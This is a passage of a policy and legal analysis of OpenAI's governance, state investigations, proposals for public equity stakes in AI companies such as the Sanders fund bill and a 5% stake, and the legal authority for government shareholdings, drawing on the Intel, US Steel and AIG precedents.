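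The committee had authority over decisions like these, but it isn't known whether anyone told it about them. Its members are part-time directors, and in September Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The committee's power to halt dangerous tests is of little use if its members hear about the tests afterwards. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack.

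The committee's independence is also in doubt. When the states approved the restructuring, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a critic, Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony is some evidence against that claim. Still, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. These nine must ignore OpenAI's profits when they judge whether a model is safe, but protect those profits in most of their other decisions. The other two are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the states' deadline for adding a second director who serves only the Foundation.

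### Investigations and the price of the restructuring

In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). California opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September. It served OpenAI with a subpoena around the start of October (California Department of Justice, 2026, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*). On November 2, Baker reported that Delaware had also served a subpoena (2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

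A subpoena can make OpenAI hand over information, but it doesn't stop a release. The California and Delaware investigations could still have more effect than the others because those two states can enforce the restructuring agreements. If internal records showed that directors had put revenue ahead of the mission on a safety question, either state could use them in court. Bonta hasn't said he plans to. When he announced the subpoena, he spoke of developers' legal responsibility to prevent cyberattacks and didn't mention the agreement.

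Critics also dispute whether the Foundation got a fair price for what it gave up in 2025. Aguilar and Bracy, of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, say that no independent appraiser confirmed the price was fair. They think a court or regulator could make OpenAI transfer more shares to the Foundation. Delaware did hire the investment bank Moelis as an independent financial adviser to analyse the deal. But Jennings didn't include Moelis's conclusions in her announcement, and California relied on OpenAI's assurance that the terms were financially fair to the nonprofit. The critics have a good case for publishing a valuation, but that case doesn't show that the price was too low.

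The attorneys general would have a similar reason to intervene if OpenAI took the government's proposed 5% stake from the Foundation's shares. The charity would lose about a fifth of its original 26% holding.

### What an initial public offering would change

OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering in June 2026 but said it hadn't decided on the timing. A listing would lower the minimum holding for a balancing suit from 2% of the company to $2 million worth of shares, which a pension fund could easily own. Investors could also bring such a suit over a delay, arguing that directors had given too little weight to profit. OpenAI's mission-only rule would be a strong defence if the delay concerned a safety question.

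State officials have mostly treated OpenAI's public offering as a matter of disclosure. In May, Montana's attorney general and nine others asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share offerings, to examine Altman's dealings with companies he had invested in. Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) reports their concern that state pension funds would be "forced buyers" of OpenAI shares through pooled investments. Aguilar and Bracy want the commission to pause the offering, or attach conditions, until OpenAI discloses the risks of its unusual governance. That would delay the sale of shares, but OpenAI could still release models.

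The Foundation's control could survive a public offering because its Class N shares are separate from any shares OpenAI would sell. The committee's approval right is less certain to survive because it depends on a contract that OpenAI has not published. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the contract would remain in force after the offering.

The Foundation's directors could also give up the Class N shares, and with them control of the company. They would have to give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. The agreement doesn't give the attorney general a veto, so the state would have to persuade a judge to stop them.

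## The proposals to give the public a stake in AI companies

Most supporters of a public stake in AI companies want ordinary people to share in the profits, but only some also want the public to have a say in what the companies build or release. The proposals range from a voluntary gift of 5% of each company to a compulsory transfer of half. By early December 2026, the US government had not announced a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic.

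| Who proposed it | Date | Size | Vehicle | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, in a policy paper | April 6, 2026 | Not stated | Public wealth fund | Returns shared among all citizens |
| Sam Altman, according to news reports | First raised in 2025; 5% figure reported on July 2, 2026 | 5% of each leading American developer | A public fund, partly modelled on Alaska's | Dividends or investments for households |
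| Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Semafor | June 2026 | Undecided | Investment accounts for children | Savings |
| Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Semafor | June 2026 | Undecided | A type of sovereign wealth fund | Not stated |
| Senator Bernie Sanders, in a bill | June 18, 2026 | 50% | A fund run by an independent commission | Direct payments, health care, education, housing |
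| Governor Gavin Newsom, in an essay | June 26, 2026 | A "major" position, no figure | National equity fund | Support for workers displaced by automation |
| Anthropic, in a policy framework | June 2026 | Not stated | Capital accounts for everyone | Priority for people in jobs exposed to AI |

### OpenAI's paper and the 5% figure

OpenAI's April paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, covers subjects from the tax system to the length of the working day in 13 pages, Goldman (2026) reported. One idea is a public wealth fund, a publicly owned fund that would hold investments and share the returns. The fund would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", including people with no investments, according to a passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. Policymakers and AI companies would jointly decide how to finance it.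 The criticism of "vague mechanisms" in a Tech Policy Press article is fair, although OpenAI called its ideas "early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page introducing the paper.

The 5% figure comes from unnamed sources. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Altman had floated the idea of each leading company giving the government a 5% stake. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* cites a person familiar with the matter who called the conversations "very preliminary". Stakes of 1% to 5% had been under discussion a month earlier. NOTUS's *Trump Is Talking With Tech Executives About Acquiring ‘Pieces’* describes a version in which companies would hand over the shares voluntarily and the government would pass on any dividends.

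Trump's officials disagreed about where the shares should go. People familiar with the talks told Semafor that Bessent wanted to use the shares to seed Trump Accounts, while Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by the state. Altman had at first imagined a cross between Trump Accounts and Alaska's fund.

Congress created Trump Accounts in 2025 as investment accounts for children, and the Treasury puts $1,000 into one for each American child born from 2025 through 2028. The money must go into low-cost funds that track a broad index of American shares. Unless Congress changed that rule, the Treasury would have to sell any OpenAI shares and deposit the cash. The accounts also wouldn't help adults who lost their jobs to AI, unless they had a child who qualified. Lutnick's fund could pay adults, but the administration would have to design it almost from scratch,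 because it gave up on a general sovereign wealth fund in 2025 over concerns about the national debt.

### Sanders' plan to take half

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on June 18. It would impose a tax that companies pay in newly issued shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund and receive nothing for them, so an investor who had owned 10% of the company would own 5%.

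The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or large AI models. It would have no phase-in, so a company with receipts of $201 million would owe half its shares. A company with other businesses would have to split off its AI business, and only that part would owe the tax.

The provision on later share issues may be the most expensive one for a growing developer. For every share a company sold to an investor or gave to an employee, it would have to give another to the fund. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March. Under the bill, investors would have received roughly half as much of the company for the same money, or OpenAI would have had to find the money elsewhere.

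Of these proposers, only Sanders treats ownership mainly as a means of control. He says the public "must have the ability to slow it down", according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the fund's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allowed. These directors could put public safety and workers' welfare ahead of profit, and nobody could sue them for doing so.

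The fund would receive half of every class of shares. Read literally, the bill includes OpenAI's Class N shares, so the Foundation could no longer choose the board alone. The commission could then oppose a release from inside the company. However, the bill forbids the commission from using its votes in ways that coordinate competitors' conduct. It could press OpenAI to delay a release, but if it pressed Anthropic to do the same at the same time, other shareholders in either company could argue that it had broken that rule.

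The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, pointed out that the bill would override the board and shareholder votes that companies normally need before issuing shares. Sanders' office argues that the companies built AI from humanity's collective knowledge and owe the public a return. That argument supports some payment, but it doesn't justify taking half of each company rather than a tenth, or taking the same share from a robotics manufacturer that trained on its own data.

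### Newsom's fund and the case for taxes

Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, wants a federal fund to take a major ownership position in the AI economy and use the revenue to support workers displaced by automation (Broadband Breakfast, *Gavin Newsom Proposes AI Equity Fund with Only a Few Details*, 2026). The plan doesn't specify how the fund would acquire its shares. Newsom is considering a run for president (Cooper, *Newsom calls for a national billionaires’ tax*, 2026), so his plan may matter more as a campaign position than as a bill in this Congress. A month earlier, he had signed an order under which California is studying "universal basic capital", which would give people assets instead of a regular income.

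Anthropic's June framework supports a similar idea, which it calls "universal pre-distributive capital accounts". "Pre-distribution" means giving people assets before the gains arrive, so they don't depend on the government to tax and redistribute them later. In 2025 Anthropic had listed taxes on computing, or on the tokens that models generate, among the ideas governments might explore. Such taxes could pay for the accounts without the government owning any shares.

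Anthropic hasn't ruled out public ownership, though. Its 2025 list included a sovereign wealth fund with stakes in AI, and Sanders quotes that passage in his bill as evidence of industry support.

A token tax would raise money whenever someone used a model, even if the developer made no profit, but the developer would probably pass some of the cost on to customers. A tax on profits would spare customers but raise little from a company that spends everything it earns on computing. Shares can gain value before a company makes a profit, but the public would have to sell them or wait for dividends to get any cash. The AI governance adviser Kevin Bankston favors taxes, writing "JUST. TAX. THEM." on X.

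### How Alaska pays its residents

In 1976, with oil revenue about to surge, Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to create the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state must put at least a quarter of its royalties and similar income from oil and other minerals into the fund. It can't spend the principal without another constitutional amendment, but the legislature can spend what the fund earns. Managers invest the money around the world in shares, bonds, property and other assets, so the fund no longer depends mainly on the price of oil.

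Since 1982, Alaska has paid a yearly dividend from its Permanent Fund to residents, including children, who have lived there for a full calendar year and intend to stay. Under the original formula, the state took 21% of the fund's net income over five years and paid out half of that. Since 2018, the legislature has drawn about 5% of the fund's average market value each year and divided the money between dividends and public services.

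Sanders' bill lists recent payments to Alaskans of $3,284 each in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The payments vary so much because politicians set the amounts. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for dividends, and the Alaska Supreme Court upheld his veto the next year, ruling that residents had no automatic right to a dividend. Sanders' fund would have the same weakness, since Congress would have to appropriate each year's payments.

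Alaska's model would be hard to copy nationally because the state has so few people. The fund holds more than $80 billion for about 740,000 residents, or more than $100,000 each. A national fund would need some $37 trillion to match that. Alaska also received cash royalties on oil it owned and could invest the money wherever it liked. A fund that received only AI shares would start with all its assets in one industry and could diversify only by selling shares.

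### What the shares would be worth

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March. It sought a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in September but settled for $1.25 trillion in the first part of a funding round that closed in early November, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). The table divides each stake among about 342 million US residents. The last column assumes the fund pays out 5% of its value each year, roughly as Alaska's fund does.

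| Stake | Total value | Value per resident | Yearly payment per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at March's valuation | $42.6 billion | $125 | $6 |
| 5% of OpenAI at November's valuation | $62.5 billion | $183 | $9 |
| 5% of OpenAI at the valuation it sought in September | $70 billion | $205 | $10 |
| 5% of six companies | $800 billion | $2,340 | $117 |
| 50% under the Sanders bill | $7 trillion | $20,500 | $1,023 |

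OpenAI's 5% would pay each person only a few dollars a year. The $7 trillion estimate comes from Sanders' office and the $800 billion one from Hill and Menke. OpenAI, at $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic, which investors valued at about $900 billion in the spring, account for only about an eighth of the $16 trillion total for six companies, so large technology companies would have to contribute most of the rest. If only OpenAI and Anthropic gave 5%, the fund would start with about $108 billion, or $314 a person.

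The fund could also sell its shares gradually. Suppose it starts with $800 billion, share prices rise by 10% a year, and at the end of each year the fund sells a tenth of the shares it was originally given. The first sale brings in $88 billion and the tenth about $207 billion. The total is:

$80 billion × (1.1 + 1.1<sup>2</sup> + … + 1.1<sup>10</sup>) = $80 billion × 17.53 ≈ $1.4 trillion

That comes to about $4,100 per resident over the decade, or $410 a year on average, after which the fund owns nothing. All the money beyond the first $800 billion comes from the assumed growth. If share prices fell by 10% a year instead, the same sales would raise about $470 billion. The calculation also assumes that the fund could sell its shares without lowering their price, which is doubtful for OpenAI because it has postponed its public offering.

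A fund that kept its shares would depend on dividends. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Semafor he expected no normal dividends from AI companies "for a very long time". His objection is especially serious for Sanders' promise to pay everyone more than $1,000 a year, which would cost about $350 billion. Large American companies pay out little more than 1% of their value in dividends each year. At 1.2%, a $7 trillion fund would receive $84 billion, or about $245 a person. The bill bars payments that would require the fund to sell shares, so it's unclear where the rest of the cash would come from.

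Sanders' office also says that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if the companies lose value. That's true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. If AI shares fell by half, the fund and the yearly payments would shrink too.

### Was a stake offered for lighter scrutiny?

The suspicion rests mainly on timing. News of the 5% idea broke on July 2, while OpenAI was waiting to release GPT-5.6, and officials approved general release five days later. OpenAI had a strong motive to please them, and a favour would have been hard to detect because there was no published standard. Axios pointed out that a government with a stake would have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit a model. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked like a "political move" to win the administration's favour.

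But Altman began pitching the idea in 2025, well before anyone asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. OpenAI published its paper on a public wealth fund in April, before Trump signed the order creating the review scheme. The news came out on July 2, but the reports don't show that Altman made a new offer that week. He also wanted OpenAI's rivals to contribute, which would have made the gift a poor way to win special treatment.

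No public document or named witness describes a bargain in July, and if there was one, neither side seems to have got much from it. OpenAI got its release without giving up any shares, and in September the White House asked it to keep new models from British testers.

The early start doesn't fully settle the question, because Altman could have found a new use for an old idea, and OpenAI had reasons to want friendly officials in 2025 too. The evidence is consistent with a company seeking general goodwill, which is common and usually legal, but it doesn't show that OpenAI offered shares in exchange for approval of a model.

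A government could also apply the pressure itself by holding back a model until the developer gave up shares. Semafor's reporter suggested in June that the export controls on Anthropic might become "a stepping stone" to public ownership. Shortly before the controls, a person familiar with the matter had told NOTUS that Anthropic wasn't discussing equity with the administration. None of the commitments Anthropic is known to have made to end the controls involves shares, so the public record doesn't support the theory.

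### Trump, the companies and Congress

On June 5, Trump told reporters on Air Force One that the public could become a partner in the AI companies. "It would be a beautiful thing," he said. "It would make 'em rich" (Axios, *Trump*, 2026). He said he was talking to the leaders of the largest companies and might invite them all to the White House within a week. No such meeting had taken place by mid-June.

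His account surprised some of the companies, according to four people cited in the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he hadn't discussed the idea with the White House. Semafor reported that executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about it, and a lobbyist doubted that even the companies that praised it would do much to make it happen. The large companies' reluctance is a bigger problem for a 5% fund than Anthropic's, because they have most of the shares.

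Republican senators were doubtful too. Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming called the proposal a "head-scratcher". John Kennedy of Louisiana raised concerns at a hearing and said he trusted the companies' leaders "like I trust the rest-stop bathroom". Vice President JD Vance was more positive and said Trump supported a public stake but preferred pre-distribution to handing out cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*.

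The idea has support on both the populist right and the progressive left, as Nolan (2026) observed, but the two groups want different things. Trump talks of making the public rich alongside the companies, while Sanders wants to be able to overrule them. Fortune (2026) reported that Sanders had no official cosponsors, even among Democrats, when he introduced his bill. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the country's main federation of trade unions, told Semafor she was sceptical of Trump's version.

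In an interview TIME published on October 1, Trump was vaguer than he had been in June. Asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that," according to Stan's (2026) *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump* reported that he firmly rejected nationalising the leading laboratories and described the government's stake in the chipmaker Intel as a profitable example of what he had in mind.

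### After the midterms

Neither OpenAI nor the government has announced an agreement on the 5% stake. Sanders will have to reintroduce his bill in the new Congress, where Democratic control of both chambers makes some form of public fund more likely. A compulsory transfer of half of each company is much less likely, because Sanders has not shown that he has enough support for it in the Democratic caucus, and Trump would almost certainly veto it.

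The elections also showed how risky a fund of AI shares could be. Investors sold AI shares heavily after the Democrats' victory because they feared new limits on data centres, and the American technology market had its worst day since April 2025, according to the Ukrainian report *Соединенные Штаты могут приобрести долю Nvidia* (Слово и дело, 2026).

Trump has turned his attention to Nvidia, which makes the chips that most frontier models run on. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* reported that on November 24 he told the New York Post he had thought about a government stake and that it was "probably not too late", though he hadn't raised it with the company. At Nvidia's market value of $3.75 trillion, a 10% stake would be worth $375 billion, six times as much as 5% of OpenAI. It would give the public a far larger share of AI profits, but no say in when OpenAI or Anthropic releases a model. A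 week after Trump's comments, *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (Charles, 2026) relayed a Semafor report that he was serious about the idea. Bessent has warned against it.

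## Setting the terms of a government stake, and the authority to take one

Depending on its terms, a 5% stake in OpenAI could give the government no say over the company's releases or a veto over all of them. Officials have many contracts to copy, because the Trump administration has made about 30 deals for stakes in companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration’s Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*. It has mostly based those deals on laws that don't mention shares.

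### Gift, purchase or the price of a permit

If OpenAI donated shares to the government, it could set terms that leave out voting rights and any promise about releases. The government would gain goodwill but no power to delay a launch. Existing law also limits which gifts agencies can accept and how they can use them. Under 31 U.S.C. 3113, the Treasury can accept shares given to reduce the national debt, but it must sell them and put the proceeds toward the debt. The Commerce Department can accept gifts that help its own work. Neither power would let officials keep the shares in a fund and pay households, so doing that would require an act of Congress.

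A government that buys a stake can bargain for more, such as test results before each launch or the company's promise not to launch until those results are in. But Congress would have to provide the money, and 5% of OpenAI would cost $62.5 billion at November's valuation.

In August 2025, the government agreed to take a stake in the chipmaker Intel in return for money it had already awarded the company as grants, $5.7 billion for factories and $3.2 billion for a secure programme to make military chips. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of August 22, a notice to investors, said the company would receive $8.87 billion and issue up to 433.3 million shares, about 9.9% of its stock. Intel got the money sooner and with fewer conditions. According to its *Form 8-K* (2025) of August 27, the Commerce Department dropped its construction milestones and its right to a share of the cash if the projects did unusually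 well.

An official who wants influence over AI releases should not copy that trade. If the government gave up Anthropic's June promises of early access and jailbreak warnings in exchange for a 9.9% stake in the company, it would have less influence over the next release than it has now.

A developer is under the most pressure when it needs the government's permission. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in return for export licences. Fortune (2025) reported that the Commerce Department was still working out the legal details after the companies had agreed. The payments gave the government no votes or veto. A similar deal over a model's release would give officials influence only until they approved the model, and they would have to bargain again over the next one.

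Such a bargain might not protect the developer either. Intel warned its investors that the agreement bound only Commerce, and that no other part of the government had promised not to obstruct it. Several agencies were involved in the June delays, so if a developer gave shares to one of them, another could still delay its releases.

It can be hard to tell whether a company sold the government a stake freely or under pressure. On August 7, 2025, Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign. Eleven days later a Commerce Department official, David Shapiro, told Intel's finance chief not to make "the mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to board minutes quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026). Shapiro said the board could refuse but that he couldn't predict the consequences. The minutes are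 good evidence of what Intel's directors were told, though a shareholder suing over the deal chose the extracts. Intel and the Commerce Department both say the deal was legal.

### Votes, no votes or a veto

Shareholders vote on directors and major changes to a company, but rarely on when it releases a product. An owner of 5% would have to influence a release through the directors. This would be especially hard at OpenAI, where the Foundation appoints them.

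Intel's terms weaken the government's votes further. Intel described the stake as passive, with no board seat or right to information. The Commerce Department must vote for the board's nominees and proposals, and against any that the board doesn't recommend. Suppose the government held OpenAI shares on these terms and other investors proposed a 60-day wait before every launch. If OpenAI's directors opposed the wait, the government would have to vote against it.

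The Intel agreement lets Commerce vote freely on proposals that would break the agreement or seriously harm the company's relationship with the government. A proposal to stop sharing models with federal testers might qualify, but an ordinary dispute about a launch date probably wouldn't.

Richard Paisner, the Intel shareholder who is suing, objects that the directors gained 9.9% of the votes for themselves. He argues in his *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026) that Intel could have issued non-voting shares. Such shares would have kept the government out of Intel's elections without strengthening the board. An owner of non-voting shares in an AI developer would have little influence over a release. It could ask to inspect company records, as Paisner did, or sue the directors, but either would usually take longer than a launch.

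A golden share carries vetoes over named decisions, whatever its economic value. The government obtained one in 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel. It is a single share that pays nothing and that the government can't sell, according to Cravath. The government can appoint one independent director, as S&P Global reported. The agreement behind the share isn't public, as Weil's *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* points out, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed decisions that need the president's consent:

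- moving the headquarters
- reducing or delaying $14 billion of promised investment
- moving production or jobs out of the United States
- closing or idling plants before agreed dates

Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* adds moving the company's legal home abroad.

None of these vetoes covers the release of a product. If OpenAI issued an identical share, the government could keep OpenAI's offices in San Francisco but couldn't delay a model. A golden share for AI would need different terms. For example, OpenAI might promise not to put a model above a stated capability level on general release without written consent, and 30 days of silence could count as consent. Without a deadline, the veto would make permanent the open-ended power that officials used in June. Because the veto would come from a contract, no statute would set out what officials had to prove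 before using it.

A warrant like Intel's, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, could be a milder form of influence. Commerce can buy up to 240.5 million more Intel shares at $20 each, but only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%. The warrant expires after five years. At Intel's closing price of $62.54 on December 1, 2026, exercising it would have been worth about $10 billion to the government. Intel can still sell the business, but its other shareholders would bear that cost.

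An AI developer could issue a warrant that the government could use only if the company released a model before finishing an agreed test. The company could still release the model early, but it would face a financial penalty. One drawback is that the size of the penalty would depend on the company's share price, not on how dangerous the model was.

### Who holds the shares, and when they can sell

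The Commerce Department holds the Intel shares. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) wrote that he held the US Steel golden share himself, and he named a Commerce official to use its powers. According to PublicSource, control will pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments when anyone else is president. A veto over AI releases on those terms would depend on one person while Trump is in office, and would need two departments to agree after he leaves.

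If the aim were to make money, the Treasury would be a natural owner and would not need a veto. A department that tests models would know better when to use a veto. An independent fund's influence would depend on the law that created it. Sanders' bill gives its fund's commissioners voting power and directors on company boards, while a fund that could only collect dividends would have no say in a launch.

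The government has owned shares before without voting them itself. After it rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, three independent trustees held the government's controlling stake for the benefit of the Treasury. The same arrangement would work for an AI developer, and the trust's terms could either bar the trustees from interfering with releases or specify when they should object.

An owner that can sell whenever it likes can also use the threat of a sale as leverage. If officials held 5% of OpenAI, they could threaten to depress the price of its public offering by selling shortly beforehand. Intel's agreement guards against this. The Commerce Department had to keep its shares for a year and can now sell them only through broadly syndicated offerings, in which a group of banks spreads the shares among many investors, so it can't sell the whole block to one of Intel's rivals.

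A fixed timetable would reduce the threat further, but it would also stop officials from choosing a good moment to sell. The Los Angeles Times calculated that the Intel stake was worth $61.7 billion on June 30, 2026, and $27.1 billion on December 1. Nobody can sell a golden share, so if its purpose is to cover the period before Congress passes a law on releases, the terms should cancel it when the law takes effect.

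### Whether an agency may own part of a company

Under the Government Corporation Control Act, an agency may "establish or acquire a corporation to act as an agency" only if a law specifically authorises it (31 U.S.C. 9102). Congress passed the Act in 1945 because agencies had been setting up companies to do public work outside congressional oversight.

A minority stake probably doesn't count as acquiring a corporation. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel wrote in *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* (September 2025) that an acquirer typically needs enough shares to exercise "functional control". An owner of 5% of OpenAI wouldn't have that control. OpenAI would also be running its own business, so it wouldn't be acting as an agency. The question isn't entirely settled, because the opinion describes only what an acquirer typically needs.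 It also repeats an older statement that an agency can't acquire a corporation unless it "holds an ownership interest or exercises legal control", but that statement doesn't specify how much of either is enough. A golden share with broad vetoes might amount to legal control, though the government could still argue that the company wasn't acting as an agency.

The Act is a bigger obstacle to a public wealth fund. If Commerce set up a corporation to hold AI shares and pay out the returns, it would be establishing a corporation to do public work. The Justice Department's opinion concerned a similar case, Natcast, a nonprofit that the Biden administration had helped create to run a chip research centre. Private trustees incorporated Natcast, but Commerce had chosen the people who selected those trustees and had written model bylaws. The department's lawyers concluded that this was unlawful, and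 that an agency couldn't avoid the Act by having private people do the incorporating. So Lutnick could probably accept a few OpenAI shares more easily than he could create a corporation to manage them.

Even if the Act doesn't apply, an agency needs some law that lets it take shares. Congress has expressly given that power to only a few bodies, such as the International Development Finance Corporation, which invests in projects abroad and may hold only minority stakes. For its Intel stake, Commerce relies on a phrase in the CHIPS Act of 2022 that allows "other transactions as may be necessary". In its opinion, the Justice Department called nearly the same phrase the "antithesis of a specific authorization", and its lawyers had given Commerce that advice orally two days before the Intel deal. The advice doesn't settle whether Commerce had the authority to make the deal, because a minority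 stake may not need specific authorisation. But it suggests that the phrase is a weak legal basis for a large shareholding.

Senators Sanders and Elizabeth Warren had proposed requiring chip companies to give the government shares or warrants in return for grants, but the Senate did not adopt their amendment. Commerce can reply that declining to require shares doesn't forbid them. Courts also expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic importance. Opponents of a stake in OpenAI could use that rule, and they would have a better case than Intel's shareholders because OpenAI has no CHIPS Act award for Commerce to convert into shares.

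The Pentagon's legal position is no stronger. Press (2026), in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes*, writes that the Pentagon has never stated a legal basis for its stakes and that the likely justifications fail. In June a Senate committee approved a bill that would give the Pentagon express authority to buy shares, according to Reason's *Trump Has Used Taxpayer Money To Purchase Stakes in Dozens of Companies* (2026). But the bill covers minerals, chemicals and batteries, and it limits investments to $500 million, which would buy 0.04% of OpenAI.

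The US Steel share has a firmer basis, since the law on foreign takeovers lets the government impose conditions to reduce a national security risk, provided the risk comes from the takeover. If a foreign company tried to buy a large part of an AI developer, officials could use this law to seek a veto over sending the model's weights abroad. They couldn't use the law to control a release by a developer whose ownership wasn't changing.

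### Shares as the price of an export licence

Officials who used export controls to hold back a model would also face a ban on charging for licences. The Export Control Reform Act says "no fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application (50 U.S.C. 4815(c)). Lawfare argues that Nvidia's and AMD's payments broke this rule, and several former officials agreed in Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025). A Commerce official told the same publication that the 15% payment wasn't written into the licences. That helps the government argue that the companies paid voluntarily, but Trump's statements suggested they would not have received the licences without paying.

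The Constitution also says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a port charge on exported cargo that the government had called a user fee, because exporters paid a percentage of the cargo's value regardless of how much they used the port. A 15% share of chip revenue has the same flaw, since it also depends on the value of what is sold.

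The government later switched to a tariff. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 chips in China in return for 25% of the revenue. A new licensing rule and a tariff took effect on January 15, 2026, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced* (2026). The chips are made in Taiwan, so the government can charge an import tariff when they pass through the United States on their way to China. This looks like an attempt to avoid the ban on export taxes, and the same approach wouldn't work for a model developed in California.

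If Commerce had offered Anthropic a licence in June in return for shares, it would have come very close to charging the forbidden fee. The government might argue that shares aren't a fee, but the rule would achieve little if officials could avoid it by asking for stock instead of cash. The government would have a better argument if it withdrew an order in return for shares, because then there might be no licence application. The ban on taxing exported "articles" is less certain to apply, since the word usually means goods and Anthropic sells a service. But it would be awkward for the government to call access to Fable 5 an export in order to restrict it, then deny that it was one when asking for payment.

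Courts have little power to review export-control decisions, so a developer challenging one would have to show that Commerce had broken a clear and mandatory limit. The ban on fees is among the clearest such limits.

### What officials may demand for a permit

The Constitution forbids the government to take private property without compensation. This limits what officials can demand from a landowner who needs a building permit. The demand must be connected, and roughly proportional, to the harm the building would do.

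In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), a Florida landowner wanted to develop 3.7 acres that were mostly wetland. The district told him to build on less land or pay for work on public wetlands several miles away, and refused the permit when he declined. The Supreme Court held that the constitutional limits on permit conditions apply to demands for money, and apply even if officials refuse the permit. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), a man had to pay a $23,420 traffic fee before he could put a prefabricated house on his land. The Court held that the fee wasn't exempt from the limits just because the county's legislature had set it.

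A demand for 5% of OpenAI would probably fail this test, because owning shares doesn't stop a hacker from using GPT-5.6. A requirement to share test results would be much more closely connected to the danger, as would a veto that officials could use only against a model with inadequate safeguards.

However, courts might not apply the test to shares at all. The cases are about land, and the Court in *Koontz* relied on the link between the payment and a particular parcel. A company that issues new shares also gives up nothing it already holds, though its existing owners' percentages shrink. And American law requires no permit to release a model, so officials would first have to find a valid power to withhold permission.

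Two cases about products may be better guides. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court let the government require a pesticide company to submit safety data, some of which officials could disclose, in return for permission to sell its product. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government defended requiring raisin growers to give up part of their crop by arguing that they had chosen to sell raisins. The Court held that selling produce isn't a special benefit for which the government can demand property. It said *Monsanto* was different because that case involved information about the hazards of a dangerous product.

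A frontier model, like a pesticide, may be hazardous, so officials could probably demand safety information before a release. Shares are more like the raisins in *Horne*, because they have value but provide no information about the hazard. *Horne* is probably a developer's best precedent against a demand for shares, though it concerned physical goods and no court is known to have applied it to newly issued shares.

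### What happened when the government took most of AIG

In September 2008 AIG was about to run out of cash. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York agreed to lend it up to $85 billion on terms that included giving the government a 79.9% stake in the company. AIG's largest shareholder, Starr International, sued for compensation in *Starr International v. United States*.

In 2015 a trial judge, Thomas Wheeler, ruled that the government had committed an illegal exaction, which means taking money or property by misusing a law. He held that the law let the Federal Reserve make emergency loans and set an interest rate, but not demand ownership as well. He awarded Starr nothing, reasoning that AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan and its shares would have been worthless, so shareholders lost nothing by giving up most of the company.

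A federal appeals court in 2017 vacated the ruling that the government had taken its stake in AIG illegally. The court held that any claim over the new shares belonged to AIG, which had issued them, so Starr lacked standing to sue on its own behalf. AIG's directors had decided in 2013 not to sue. The appeals court never decided whether the government was allowed to take the stake.

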